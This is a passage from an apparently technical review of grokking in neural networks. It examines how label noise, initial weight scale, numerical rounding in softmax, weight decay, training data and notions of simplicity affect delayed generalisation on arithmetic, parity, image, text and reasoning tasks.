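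### Labels that change at every step

Once a network has fitted wrong labels that stay the same throughout training, those labels stop changing its weights. If the wrong labels change at random at every step, the network can never fit them, so its weights keep moving.

Theory treats this second kind of label noise as a regulariser. Blanc and colleagues, whom Xu and colleagues credit with noticing delayed generalisation before Power and colleagues, analysed it for squared error. A model with two weights, u and v, shows the effect. Its prediction is uv and the right answer is 1. If the error at some step is r, gradient descent with learning rate α changes u by −αrv and v by −αru, which gives

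$$u_{\text{new}}^2-v_{\text{new}}^2=(1-\alpha^2r^2)\,(u^2-v^2)$$

With a fixed label, right or wrong, r soon reaches zero and the imbalance between the two weights stops changing. With fresh label noise of standard deviation σ at every step, r² averages about σ² and the imbalance keeps shrinking, while the product uv stays close to 1. Weights that start at 4 and 0.25 therefore drift towards 1 and 1, and their squared norm falls from about 16 to 2, although the loss does not penalise it. With α = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the imbalance falls by a factor of e in about 40,000 steps, as it would under weight decay of λ = 0.00125.

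In this example, fresh label noise is another way to reduce the weight norm. In larger networks, it favours weights where small changes affect the predictions less, and these need not have the smallest norm. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested fresh label noise on modular addition. A good test would train two sets of networks with the same share of wrong labels, fixed in one set and redrawn at every step in the other.

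### Learning features late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to how slowly a network changes its internal features. In lazy training, the network's outputs respond almost linearly to its weights. It combines the features it started with, like the kernel methods that Mohamadi and colleagues studied. In rich training, the features change. Kumar and colleagues argue that a network groks when it first fits the training data lazily and later learns better features.

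They worked this out for a network that learns a quadratic function of D random inputs. The right answer for an input x is (β · x)²/2, where β is a fixed direction, and the network computes

$$f(x)=\frac{A}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i+\frac{\eta}{2}h_i^2\right),\qquad h_i=w_i\cdot x$$

Here N is the number of neurons, A scales the output and η determines how much of the quadratic function the initial features can express. The target has no linear part, but when η is small, the initial features are mostly linear. The network therefore first fits its training examples with a linear function, which makes the test error rise. The test error falls once the weights begin to line up with β.

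A network that stays lazy needs on the order of D²/η examples to generalise, while one that learns features needs only about D, so grokking is possible when the training set size is between these amounts. In one experiment, networks with 50 training examples never generalised, those with 120 generalised late, and with 500 the training and test errors fell together.

The output scale A sets the length of the delay. If A is 100 times as large, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to fit the data, so the features hardly change. Multiplying all the initial weights by σ has almost the same effect as multiplying A by σ². On this account, large initial weights delay generalisation because they make training lazy, and the weight norm has no separate role.

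To test this, Kumar and colleagues changed A in Nanda and colleagues' transformer without changing the initial weights. The delay disappeared at A = 0.15 and grew at larger values. *Position* (2025) lists several equivalent remedies, including smaller initial weights and larger targets. All of them reduce the size of the initial weights relative to the target.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a small network on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. Its norm rose as it grokked. They conclude that neither a falling norm nor circuit efficiency can be the general explanation. The example rules out a falling norm, but it is weaker evidence against circuit efficiency. Efficiency compares how large the weights must be for two solutions to produce the same scores, and the early lazy fit was imperfect. A network's norm can rise because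 it is fitting the data better, even if memorising equally well would have taken still larger weights.

Weight decay can also play a role in the lazy-to-rich account. With A = 0.5, the transformer had a long delay at λ = 1 and none at λ = 5. Raising A to 1.4 at λ = 5 brought the delay back. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay ends lazy training because it shrinks every weight, including those that would have to stay unchanged for the features to remain the same. Boursier and colleagues, in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), likewise describe weight decay as triggering or speeding up the change, which tends to come much later and less sharply without it.

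One of Kumar and colleagues' measurements limits their theory. The transformer trained with AdamW stopped behaving linearly early in training but still generalised late, so leaving the lazy regime was not enough for it to learn the rule. They describe their mechanism as sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

### Rounding errors under cross-entropy

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* why networks trained with cross-entropy so often fail to grok without weight decay. A network that already gets every training example right can enlarge its weights, which scales up all its scores in proportion and reduces the loss without the network learning anything.

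Prieto and colleagues found that once the network has memorised the training data, its weight updates mostly follow this scaling direction. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the two reached 0.9, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction.

The scores eventually become too large for the computer's arithmetic. Standard 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so adding less than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. To work out the probability of the right answer, the computer divides 1 by

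$$1+e^{-m}$$

where m is the margin, the right answer's lead over all the others combined. Once m exceeds about 16.6, the sum rounds to 1. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the right answer's score. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the example of three answers with scores of 9, −9 and −9. The true loss is about 0.00000003, but standard software returns zero.

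Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse, after the function that turns scores into probabilities. They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition with p = 113, without weight decay. With enough data, the networks started to generalise but stopped when the collapse set in. The collapse happened later with 64-bit arithmetic, and earlier with less data because smaller training sets are easier to fit. With 40% of the table, it happened before test accuracy had improved at all. Removing the gradient for the right answers from epoch 6,000 also stopped progress in a network that had been generalising normally.

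They then replaced the exponentials in softmax with a function that grows only linearly. The same networks now grokked without regularisation, while their weight norms rose substantially. This doesn't isolate the effect of rounding errors, however, because the new function also makes the gradient shrink much more slowly as the scores grow, which might have helped even with exact arithmetic.

Barron and colleagues ran a cleaner test, keeping the original loss and changing only how accurately it was computed. They trained networks on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With both calculations, test accuracy reached 61% at about step 1,250. It then fell to 23% with the standard calculation but rose to 85% with the accurate one. Rounding errors can therefore make a network lose test accuracy that it would otherwise have kept.

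#### An optimiser that removes the delay

Preventing the collapse allows late generalisation, but it does not explain why generalisation is late. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to the scaling itself. Their modified optimiser, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights θ:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\left(g-\frac{\theta_t\cdot g}{\theta_t\cdot\theta_t}\,\theta_t\right)$$

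For example, if the weights are (3, 0) and the gradient is (−2, 1), ⊥Grad uses only (0, 1). With this change to plain gradient descent, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. In another comparison, a network generalised sooner with ⊥Grad than with the best value of weight decay.

The result is strong evidence that grokking does not require the weight norm to fall. Each step of this optimiser is at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem it can only increase the norm. But the optimiser also prevents the rapid growth that scaling up the weights would cause. This fits the earlier finding in *Omnigrok* that holding the norm at a small fixed value almost removed the delay. Runaway weight growth appears to be a large part of the problem under cross-entropy, and shrinking the weights afterwards is only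 one way to address it.

On this account, weight decay works because it shrinks the weights along the same line that scaling enlarges them. At first, scaling reduces the loss by more than it increases the weight penalty, so the scores keep growing. Once the two balance, only the other parts of the gradient can make progress, and the network generalises. Prieto and colleagues therefore see the main roles of weight decay as preventing rounding errors and stopping needless scaling. They give no formula for the delay, so the earlier explanations of why it is roughly proportional to 1/λ are still needed. They also don't explain why the rest of the gradient leads to the rule rather than to a better way of memorising, a question that circuit efficiency addresses.

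#### Other regularisers and a case that doesn't fit

If scaling causes the delay, other ways of restraining the scores should work too. Adding the size of the scores to the loss led to grokking without weight decay. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right answer to the others, prevented the collapse but led to only partial generalisation. Under cross-entropy, redrawing a share of the labels at random at every step has the same average effect as label smoothing. Such label noise might therefore have the same drawback, although the randomness could also help in ways that smoothing does not.

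An L1 penalty, which shrinks every weight by the same amount, is less reliable. Prieto and colleagues report that Nanda and colleagues consistently saw no grokking when they used it on transformers. Scaling adds more to large weights than to small ones, so a constant amount of shrinkage may be too weak for the largest weights.

Results with squared error are harder to explain. Squared error limits scaling, because scores that overshoot their targets increase the loss, and this may be why Gromov's and Kumar and colleagues' shallow networks could generalise without regularisation. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same settings, and changing the output scale A did not help. Neither rounding errors nor lazy training alone accounts for this, so depth seems to create another obstacle to generalisation that regularisation helps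 overcome.

### Spikes in the training loss

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) had already repeated the division experiment without weight decay in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, using a similar transformer and Adam. Training accuracy was high by step 300, but test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In between, the weights of the last layer grew rapidly, then the training loss spiked and the growth levelled off, and the cycle began again. Test accuracy often jumped at the spikes. Thilak and colleagues concluded that, without regularisation, grokking happens almost exclusively at the start of these "slingshots".

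Rounding errors now explain the spikes. Normally the gradients for all the scores add up to zero, because raising one answer's probability lowers the others'. When rounding turns the gradient for the right answer into zero, the small gradients for the wrong answers remain, so the total is no longer zero. Liu and colleagues show that this imbalance makes the last layer's average weights and the average signal entering that layer amplify each other.

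With Adam, the imbalance causes a spike in the loss. When the margin of some examples falls back below the rounding threshold, their gradients become nonzero again, but Adam still divides by the tiny gradient size of the preceding steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the resulting step was typically about 50 times as large as the one before and sent the loss back to the level of random guessing. Computing the loss alone in 64-bit arithmetic was enough to remove the spikes.

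It is less clear whether the spikes help. Thilak and colleagues suppressed them by raising ε, a small constant in the denominator of Adam's update. With ε = 0.00001, the network had not generalised after 500,000 training steps. But a large ε also makes Adam's updates much smaller once the gradients are tiny, and Prieto and colleagues found that this alone can stop learning. The network may therefore have failed to generalise because its updates were too small, rather than because the spikes were gone. Liu and colleagues did see test accuracy rise in jumps during modular division, one at each spike.

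Barron and colleagues argue that the effect depends on what else controls the weights. If the network normalises its signals before the last layer, larger weights in the earlier layers leave the scores unchanged but make each update relatively smaller. A spike that enlarges those weights therefore lowers the effective learning rate, which may help. In their experiment without normalisation or weight decay, a single spike caused the fall from 61% to 23%.

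With weight decay, the spikes only hurt generalisation. On addition with p = 31 and λ = 1, networks averaged 94% test accuracy with the standard loss and 100% with the accurate one, which also made all five seeds generalise sooner. Weight decay doesn't prevent the spikes at Adam's usual settings because the margin keeps growing until it reaches about ln(1/ε). With the default ε of 10<sup>−8</sup>, this limit is 18.4, just above the rounding threshold of 16.6. With an ε of 10<sup>−7</sup>, it is 16.1, which is below the threshold, so there are no spikes.

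Slingshots are therefore at most an occasional substitute for weight decay. Thilak and colleagues never saw them with SGD, so slingshots cannot explain Gromov's results. Nanda and colleagues also found that many one-layer transformers grokked with weight decay and no spikes.

### A weak signal that weight decay can suppress

In the model that Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, published in October, weight decay can prevent generalisation. The task is to tell two classes apart. One input feature gives the class exactly but is small, equal to s for one class and −s for the other. Another d features are random numbers of ordinary size that have nothing to do with the class. The model's prediction is

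$$f=uv\,x_1+w\cdot z$$

where x<sub>1</sub> is the useful feature, z is the list of random ones, and u, v and w are the weights. The useful feature contributes c = suv to the score of the right class, and the model has learned the rule when c reaches 1.

With few examples, some random features will match the training labels by chance. The weights w exploit these matches quickly because the features are large, so training accuracy soon becomes high. The useful feature produces only a weak gradient, and c grows slowly along an S-shaped curve:

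$$\frac{dc}{dt}\approx 2s\left(1-\frac{d}{n}\right)c\,(1-B-c),\qquad B=\frac{\lambda}{s\,(1-d/n)}$$

where n is the number of training examples. No weight decay is needed, because at λ = 0 the training error that remains still pushes c towards 1.

The ratio d/n matters because the random features can fit roughly that share of the training labels, which leaves less error for the useful feature to correct. With s = 0.01, 400 examples and c starting at 0.001, Gning and Dohmatob's formula gives about 740 time units to reach 95% test accuracy with 200 random features, and about 4,250 with 360. The delay grows further when d is close to n, because even small leftover weights on the random features spoil predictions on new inputs. With more random features than examples, the model can fit the labels without the useful feature and does no better than chance on new data.

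Weight decay makes matters worse in this model. For 400 examples and 360 random features, the formulas give:

| λ | Time to 95% test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,250 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 5,170 | 99.9% |
| 0.00015 | 6,210 | 97% |
| 0.0002 | never | 91% |
| 0.001 | never | 50% |

The upper limit on λ for reaching 95% is about 0.00017. It rises in proportion to the strength of the signal, so with s = 0.1 it is about 0.0017. Gning and Dohmatob's simulations are consistent with these limits, since at λ = 0.001 the model failed with the weaker signal and succeeded with the stronger one.

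Weight decay hurts here because it favours small weights, and the rule needs larger weights than memorising does. For c to reach 1 with s = 0.01, the product uv must be 100, which takes a squared norm of at least 200. The best fit that uses only the random features has a squared norm of about 9, although it leaves some training error. This complements the weight-norm account, since the same preference for small weights helps when the rule needs smaller weights than memorising.

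Modular addition seems to be a case of the first kind, because moderate weight decay speeds up learning there. A more basic difference is also that a network learning modular addition has to construct its own useful feature, while Gning and Dohmatob's model is given one and only has to amplify it.

### Keeping the rule without weight decay

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* removed weight decay from a network that had already grokked a task with nested brackets, and the network largely kept the rule, with accuracy falling by only 0.009. The paper concludes that weight decay drives the later compression of the solution but not generalisation itself. The experiment supports the claim about compression better than the claim about generalisation, because the network had already learned the rule when weight decay was removed.

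Networks trained without weight decay can lose the rule if training continues much longer. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, this happened after about ten million steps, and the networks' norm kept rising throughout. In an otherwise identical experiment with λ = 0.01, the norm fell or levelled off and test accuracy stayed at its peak. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) did report some decline with λ = 0.01, but much less than without weight decay. Most grokking experiments stop long before ten million steps, so a network that would later lose the rule would look like a lasting success.

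## Whether the same factors matter for parity, images and language

On other tasks too, networks tend to generalise later when they have less training data, and moderate weight decay usually makes them generalise sooner. With images and ordinary text, however, researchers have mostly needed unusually large initial weights to get a clear delay. Hardly anyone has tested how fixed wrong labels affect the delay outside arithmetic.

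### Sparse parity

Truong and colleagues saw no delay on sparse parity, the odd-or-even task. When three hidden bits out of 50 determine the label, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. About 15 labelled strings contain enough information to identify the right set, but finding it is hard because a guess with two of the three bits right predicts the label no better than chance.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, mostly trained networks on new random strings at every step. Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly, even though the weights on the hidden bits had been growing steadily. Since there was no fixed training set to memorise, a late jump in accuracy doesn't require memorisation.

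Barak and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on fixed sets of m strings, using SGD with batches of 32. With many strings, training and test accuracy rose together. With fewer, the network fitted its training strings early and learned the rule much later, and with too few it never did. Stronger weight decay let the network generalise from a wider range of m, but training failed when the decay was too strong. This is the same pattern as in modular addition. The networks could learn from far fewer than n<sup>k</sup> strings, where n is the length of the string and k the number of hidden bits (n<sup>k</sup> is 125,000 for n = 50 and k = 3). They present training curves but don't measure the delays, so the experiment shows the direction of both effects but not their size.

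The training fraction is a poor measure of data for parity. There are about 10<sup>15</sup> strings of 50 bits, so a training set of 100,000 contains only one in ten billion of them. The relevant measure is how many examples the network has relative to the difficulty of finding the hidden bits.

Their theory gives a rough idea of that difficulty. At the start of training, the gradient for a hidden bit is slightly larger than for the other bits, by an amount proportional to n<sup>−(k−1)/2</sup> in the case they prove. An average over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m, which must be smaller than this difference for the hidden bits to stand out. If a share q of the labels is flipped, the difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2q. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed is then

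$$m \sim \frac{n^{k-1}}{(1-2q)^2}$$

Flipping 10% of the labels multiplies this number by about 1.6, flipping 25% multiplies it by 4, and flipping 49% multiplies it by 2,500. The formula applies to reading the hidden bits from a single gradient. It does not set a minimum for grokking, because a network can use the same examples many times.

In Barak and colleagues' label-noise experiments, networks learned the three hidden bits of a 50-bit parity even when 49% of the labels were flipped. They measured accuracy on correct labels and used five seeds per setting. Training took much longer with heavy noise and small batches, and accuracy did not always reach 100% at a constant learning rate.

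These runs used new examples throughout, so the network could not memorise the wrong labels. They show that noise slows learning, but they don't measure a grokking delay. The noise levels are also hard to compare with those in modular addition. A parity label has only two values, so flipping half the labels removes all information about the rule. With 113 possible answers, the right one is still far more common than any single wrong one even when 80% of labels are wrong, because the errors are spread over the other 112. The closest result for fixed wrong labels is the earlier proof by Xu and colleagues for four clusters, whose classes follow a two-bit parity.

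### Images, reviews and molecules

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues produced delayed generalisation on three ordinary tasks by shrinking the training set and multiplying all the starting weights by a constant, as their L-and-U picture predicts.

| Task | Training set | Starting weights | Weight decay λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 of 60,000 images | 9 times normal | varied | test accuracy improved long after the fit |
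| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | 1,000 reviews | 6 times normal | 1 | fitted within 100 steps, began to generalise around step 1,000 |
| Predicting a property of molecules (QM9) | 200 molecules | 3 times normal | 0 | test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000 |

The changes to the starting weights are large. In a network with three layers of weights, making every weight nine times as large multiplies the outputs by roughly 9³ = 729. Kumar and colleagues' account of lazy training also predicts a delay from such a change, so these experiments can't establish that the weight norm itself is the cause. Liu and colleagues call the approach "a bit artificial" and say the delays are weaker than in arithmetic. With normal starting weights, they saw no delay on any of the three tasks.

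Data and weight decay acted in the usual directions on the digits. The time to generalise rose rapidly as the training set shrank towards a minimum size, and a larger set reduced or removed the delay even when the starting weights were large. The time to generalise was inversely proportional to λ, but only between about 0.1 and 1. Stronger decay interfered with training, while networks with weaker decay generalised sooner than this relationship predicts, perhaps because something else in training also favoured the better solution. For modular addition, Liu and colleagues found that inverse proportionality held over roughly two orders of magnitude.

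The other two tasks give weaker evidence about weight decay. The molecule network generalised late without any weight decay. In the review experiment, the comparison network had both normal starting weights and no weight decay, so either change, or both together, could explain why it had no delay.

Liu and colleagues attribute the delay in arithmetic to the network having to find an orderly representation of the numbers, whereas the pixels of a digit already represent it quite well. To test this, they gradually replaced each image with one whose pixels directly encoded the answer. Even with this ideal input, the training and test losses changed little, while a similar change in the representation for addition had a large effect on the test loss. A network that has only fitted its training images can therefore do reasonably well on new ones, which leaves less room for a late jump in test accuracy.

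### Small transformers trained on reviews

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* applied the same method to one-layer transformers, with starting weights ten times the normal size, λ = 0.01 and no dropout. On IMDb, the network fitted its training reviews by about step 20,000, but its test accuracy stayed near chance (50%). After about 350,000 steps, it jumped to about 87%.

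The settings may cause most of this delay. With the learning rate of 0.001 used here, weight decay removes 0.001% of each weight per step. At that rate, weight decay alone would take ln(10)/0.00001, or about 230,000 steps, to undo a tenfold enlargement of the weights. The delay is therefore weak evidence that a normally trained language model would show a similar one.

The effect of training set size was also less clear than in arithmetic. The network reached about 67% accuracy even when trained on small shares of the IMDb training set, so it had learned something useful below the supposed critical size. With more data, accuracy rose to about 80%, but the time to generalise levelled off at around 400,000 steps instead of falling. This fits poorly with the paper's hypothesis that extra data beyond the critical size speeds up learning.

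The Yelp dataset has about 352,000 training reviews, and generalisation lagged behind fitting when the network trained on only a tenth of them. With larger shares, the two happened at about the same time. Cutting the data from 100% to 10% lowered test accuracy by only about five percentage points, whereas the same cut in modular addition can turn perfect accuracy into failure. This is probably partly because a single word such as "terrible" predicts the label of many reviews, so a network can classify many of them correctly without learning a complete rule.

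On IMDb, larger networks needed more data to reach 80% accuracy, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found for modular addition. The paper suggests that its weak regularisation makes the task unusually hard for large networks. Larger language models usually learn more from the same data, so this result probably reflects these settings more than language in general.

### Basic facts and deductions

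A language model may have learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, but still fail to combine the two facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on such deductions in an invented world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 random facts about its relations to other entities. The training set contained all these facts and some of the facts that follow from combining two of them. The test set contained other combinations.

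The network trained with 7.2 deduced facts for every basic one passed 99% training accuracy after about 14,000 steps, but its test accuracy had not exceeded 9.2% by then. Test accuracy became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. Raising the ratio of deduced to basic facts shortened the delay, and at a ratio of 18 the network reached 96.7% test accuracy before it had finished fitting the training set.

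Wang and colleagues then added entities while holding the ratio at 9. The gap between the training and test curves hardly changed, and they conclude that the distribution of the data matters rather than its size. However, they measured the gap in epochs, and a larger training set takes more steps per epoch, so the delay in steps did grow.

The ratio also determines the fraction of possible deductions used in training. After 5% of the basic facts were set aside for a separate test, 38,000 remained, and combining these gives about 722,000 deductions, or 19 per basic fact. A ratio of 7.2 therefore means training on about 38% of the possible deductions, and a ratio of 18 means training on about 95%. Adding entities at a fixed ratio leaves the fraction unchanged. The result is therefore consistent with the modular addition finding that the fraction matters, and contradicts only the idea that the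 total number of examples is decisive.

The two tasks still differ in how often each item appears as the dataset grows. With modular addition, training on the same fraction of a larger table removed the delay. Each number then appears in more training pairs, so the network has more evidence about it. In the invented world, adding entities leaves each basic fact in about the same number of deductions.

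Circuit efficiency explains the effect of the ratio well. A network that memorises must store every basic and every deduced fact. One that has learned to combine facts needs at most two copies of the basic facts, one for each step of the deduction. If φ is the ratio, then

$$\frac{\text{facts stored by memorising}}{\text{facts stored by combining}} \ge \frac{1+\varphi}{2}$$

which is 5 at φ = 9 and 9.5 at φ = 18. Adding entities raises both amounts equally, so the advantage stays the same. The explanation also implies that stronger weight decay should speed up the switch, and Wang and colleagues confirmed this at φ = 9.

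A high ratio does not help with every kind of new case. When the test used basic facts that no training deduction had included, the networks learned to compare two entities but never to combine two facts, even after 2 million steps. The network stores the second copy of a fact only if training deductions use that fact in the second step. Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers let both use the same stored facts, which partly solved the problem, though learning was slow.

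#### Raising the ratio with synthetic facts

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried the same approach on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The dataset has only about one deduced fact for every two basic ones. They used a language model to write more of both, which raised the ratio to 8 deduced facts per basic fact for questions comparing two places and 6.25 for questions combining two facts. They trained a small transformer from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps with λ = 1.

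On comparison questions about facts that no training deduction had used, accuracy rose from 59% with the original data to 96%. On questions that combined such facts, it rose only from 3% to 7%, although it reached 93% on new combinations of familiar facts. The same difference between the two kinds of question appeared in the invented world. Gains were also smaller when the network had to read whole Wikipedia paragraphs instead of short statements.

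The success on comparisons is limited evidence that the ratio matters, because the additions increased the comparison data from 180 facts to 9,000, changing both the ratio and the total amount of data. The questions were also simple, such as whether two places are in the same country, and Abramov and colleagues report the best of three runs.

They also found, to their surprise, that false synthetic facts can strengthen reasoning. These facts differ from label noise. Suppose the training set includes the false fact that the Louvre is in Spain and the deduction that the Louvre and the Prado are in the same country. The deduction follows correctly from the false fact, so the example still teaches the rule, whereas the kind of noise used for modular addition would make the deduction itself wrong. Their main experiments do not compare true synthetic facts with the same number of false ones, so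 it is unclear whether the falsehoods or the extra examples helped.

### Why a training fraction is hard to define for text

A training fraction requires a complete list of possible examples, such as an addition table, which text doesn't have. Even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> sequences of 20 words, most of them nonsense, and researchers have no agreed way to count the rest. Counting documents doesn't solve the problem, because one document may repeat another almost word for word or express the same fact differently.

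Grokking is also harder to identify in pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection. The model sees most passages about once, so its loss on each new batch already measures performance on unseen text, and it has no early period of repeatedly fitting a fixed training set. The abilities researchers care about, such as solving mathematics problems, also differ from the training task of predicting the next word, so training and test accuracy don't measure the same thing.

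The experiments with invented facts avoid these problems because researchers can list every possible deduction. Researchers studying real pretraining have to choose a substitute for the training set, and the size of any delay they measure depends on that choice.

### Delayed generalisation during pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten versions of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each version to follow instructions, then tested it on benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and science.

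The model memorised different groups of passages at different times, and its performance on related questions improved some time after it memorised each group. This delay was longer for groups that the model memorised later. Li and colleagues call this local grokking, as opposed to a single jump in performance on the whole test set.

A settled loss may not mean that the model has memorised a passage. As they note, the loss can settle before the model has seen the passage, because the model can already predict the text from what it has learned elsewhere. They also paired questions with passages by matching groups with similar wording or content. Similarity does not show that the passages taught the model to answer the questions, so the measured delay may partly reflect the matching. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object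 that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the improvement came from pretraining, and that there is no held-out set comparable to the training passages.

OLMoE sends each piece of text through a selection of specialised subnetworks. After the loss had settled, the selections for different passages became more alike, and this similarity correlated with benchmark accuracy at above 0.9 in absolute value. But the correlations come from at most ten versions of one model, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

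Muckatira and colleagues built a closer equivalent of a training and test set. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches", and counted the model as correct if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. A pair counted as exposed if either short phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and measured how much later accuracy reached 80% on the unexposed pairs. The table gives the results for the 60-million-parameter model:

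| Grammatical contrast | Delay in steps | Seeds with a significant delay |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| Sentences beginning "There is" | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

In a significance test, randomly dividing the same pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such long delays. This rules out group size as the cause, but not word frequency. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words sooner whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. Comparing exposed and unexposed phrases with equally common words would separate the effect of exposure from that of word frequency.

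The division also covers the whole training period, so a pair counts as exposed even if its phrase first appears after the model has reached 80% accuracy. And the model has met the same grammatical rule in many other phrases, so the unexposed pairs are not new in the way that unseen sums are. The results are good evidence that early in pretraining, models handle some familiar phrases before similar unfamiliar ones, but much weaker evidence that models switch from memorising to using a rule.

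Neither study varied the amount of data, weight decay or noise, so neither can show whether these factors control the delay during pretraining.

### Which effects carry over

The effect of training data has the broadest support. In parity, digit recognition and deduction, networks with less of the relevant data generalised later or not at all, although the useful way to measure the amount of data differed between tasks. The task using reviews is a partial exception, because accuracy declined gradually with less data and extra data did not always speed up learning.

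Weight decay also matters in these settings, though the evidence is narrower. It widened the range of training sets that worked for parity, and it sped up generalisation on deductions and, within limits, on digit images when the starting weights were enlarged. For noise, the parity experiments show only that random errors in a stream of new examples slow learning. No comparable test measures how fixed wrong labels affect the delay on images or text.

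Researchers could test this directly in pretraining by adding an invented rule, with a known number of possible cases, to the training text. They could include different fractions of the cases, repeat them a set number of times, make some of the answers wrong and vary the weight decay, while testing the model on the cases left out.

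## In what sense regularisation favours simpler solutions

A common explanation of grokking is that regularisation moves a network from a complicated solution to a simpler one, which is the right rule. "Simpler" has at least six meanings here, and a penalty that makes a network simpler in one sense can leave it unchanged or make it more complicated in another.

### Six meanings of "simple"

In its most familiar sense, a simple solution is one with a small weight norm. The norm is useful only for comparing networks that fit the data equally well, because the network with the smallest norm has every weight at zero and has learned nothing. Another definition accounts for fit by calling a network simple if it has a large margin relative to its norm. The margin is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, on the training example where that lead is smallest. This definition is close to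 the idea of circuit efficiency.

A network can also be simple because it uses few frequencies or neurons, or because its weight matrices have low rank. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another and stretches it by different amounts in different perpendicular directions. These amounts are the singular values σ<sub>i</sub>, and the rank is the number of them above zero. In trained networks hardly any are exactly zero, so researchers usually measure the effective rank:

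$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\Big),\qquad q_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

A matrix with two equal singular values and no others has an effective rank of 2. If one is nine times the other, the effective rank is 1.4.

The two remaining meanings of "simple" are that the solution lies in a flat minimum, as in the earlier discussion of training noise, and that it has a short description. A network has a short description if a small file is enough to reconstruct it or one that behaves almost identically.

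Halving every weight halves the norm but leaves the rank and the frequencies unchanged. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) points out that the norm is also a poor guide to description length, because small weights can still store fine detail. For example, recording a weight between 0 and 1 to the nearest 0.001 takes about ten bits, and halving its range saves only one bit.

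### What changes before, during and after the jump

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tracked several of these measures as networks learned addition with p = 97. They trained a one-layer transformer with cross-entropy and λ = 1, and a two-layer network of squaring neurons with squared error and λ = 0.01. They dated the jump to the first step when test accuracy reached 95%.

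All 29 transformers that generalised had memorised their training data by step 250, but their test accuracy jumped much later, between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the matrix leading into the middle layer began to fall about 1,900 steps before the jump on average, by which time test accuracy had usually started to rise. It fell most steeply about 900 steps after the jump, whether the jump was early or late. In the squaring network, the effective rank did not begin to fall until about 6,400 steps after the jump.

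| Measure | When it changed |
|---|---|
| Weight norm | mostly before the jump in Manir and Rupa's runs; still growing long after it in Mehendale and Chopra's squaring network |
| Margin | in the squaring network, from 0.03 shortly before the jump to 0.47 about 7,000 steps after it |
| Concentration on single frequencies | before the jump, but also in networks that never generalised |
| Effective rank | during the jump or well after it |
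| Description length | rose during memorisation, then fell as test accuracy rose |
| Flatness | unclear, because the evidence described earlier compares different networks |

The margins in the table are not divided by the weight norm, so larger weights may account for part of the increase. The first layer's norm was 726 at step 20,000, up from about 158 at random initialisation.

Studies differ on when rank falls relative to generalisation. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the two coincide. In the simple networks of *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, however, the embedding's effective rank took at least 10,000 steps to settle after the jump to generalisation. Architecture explains part of the difference. In a transformer without layer normalisation, 87% of the fall in rank had happened by the jump, compared with 25% when layer normalisation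 was added. That comparison used few seeds, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the exact figures.

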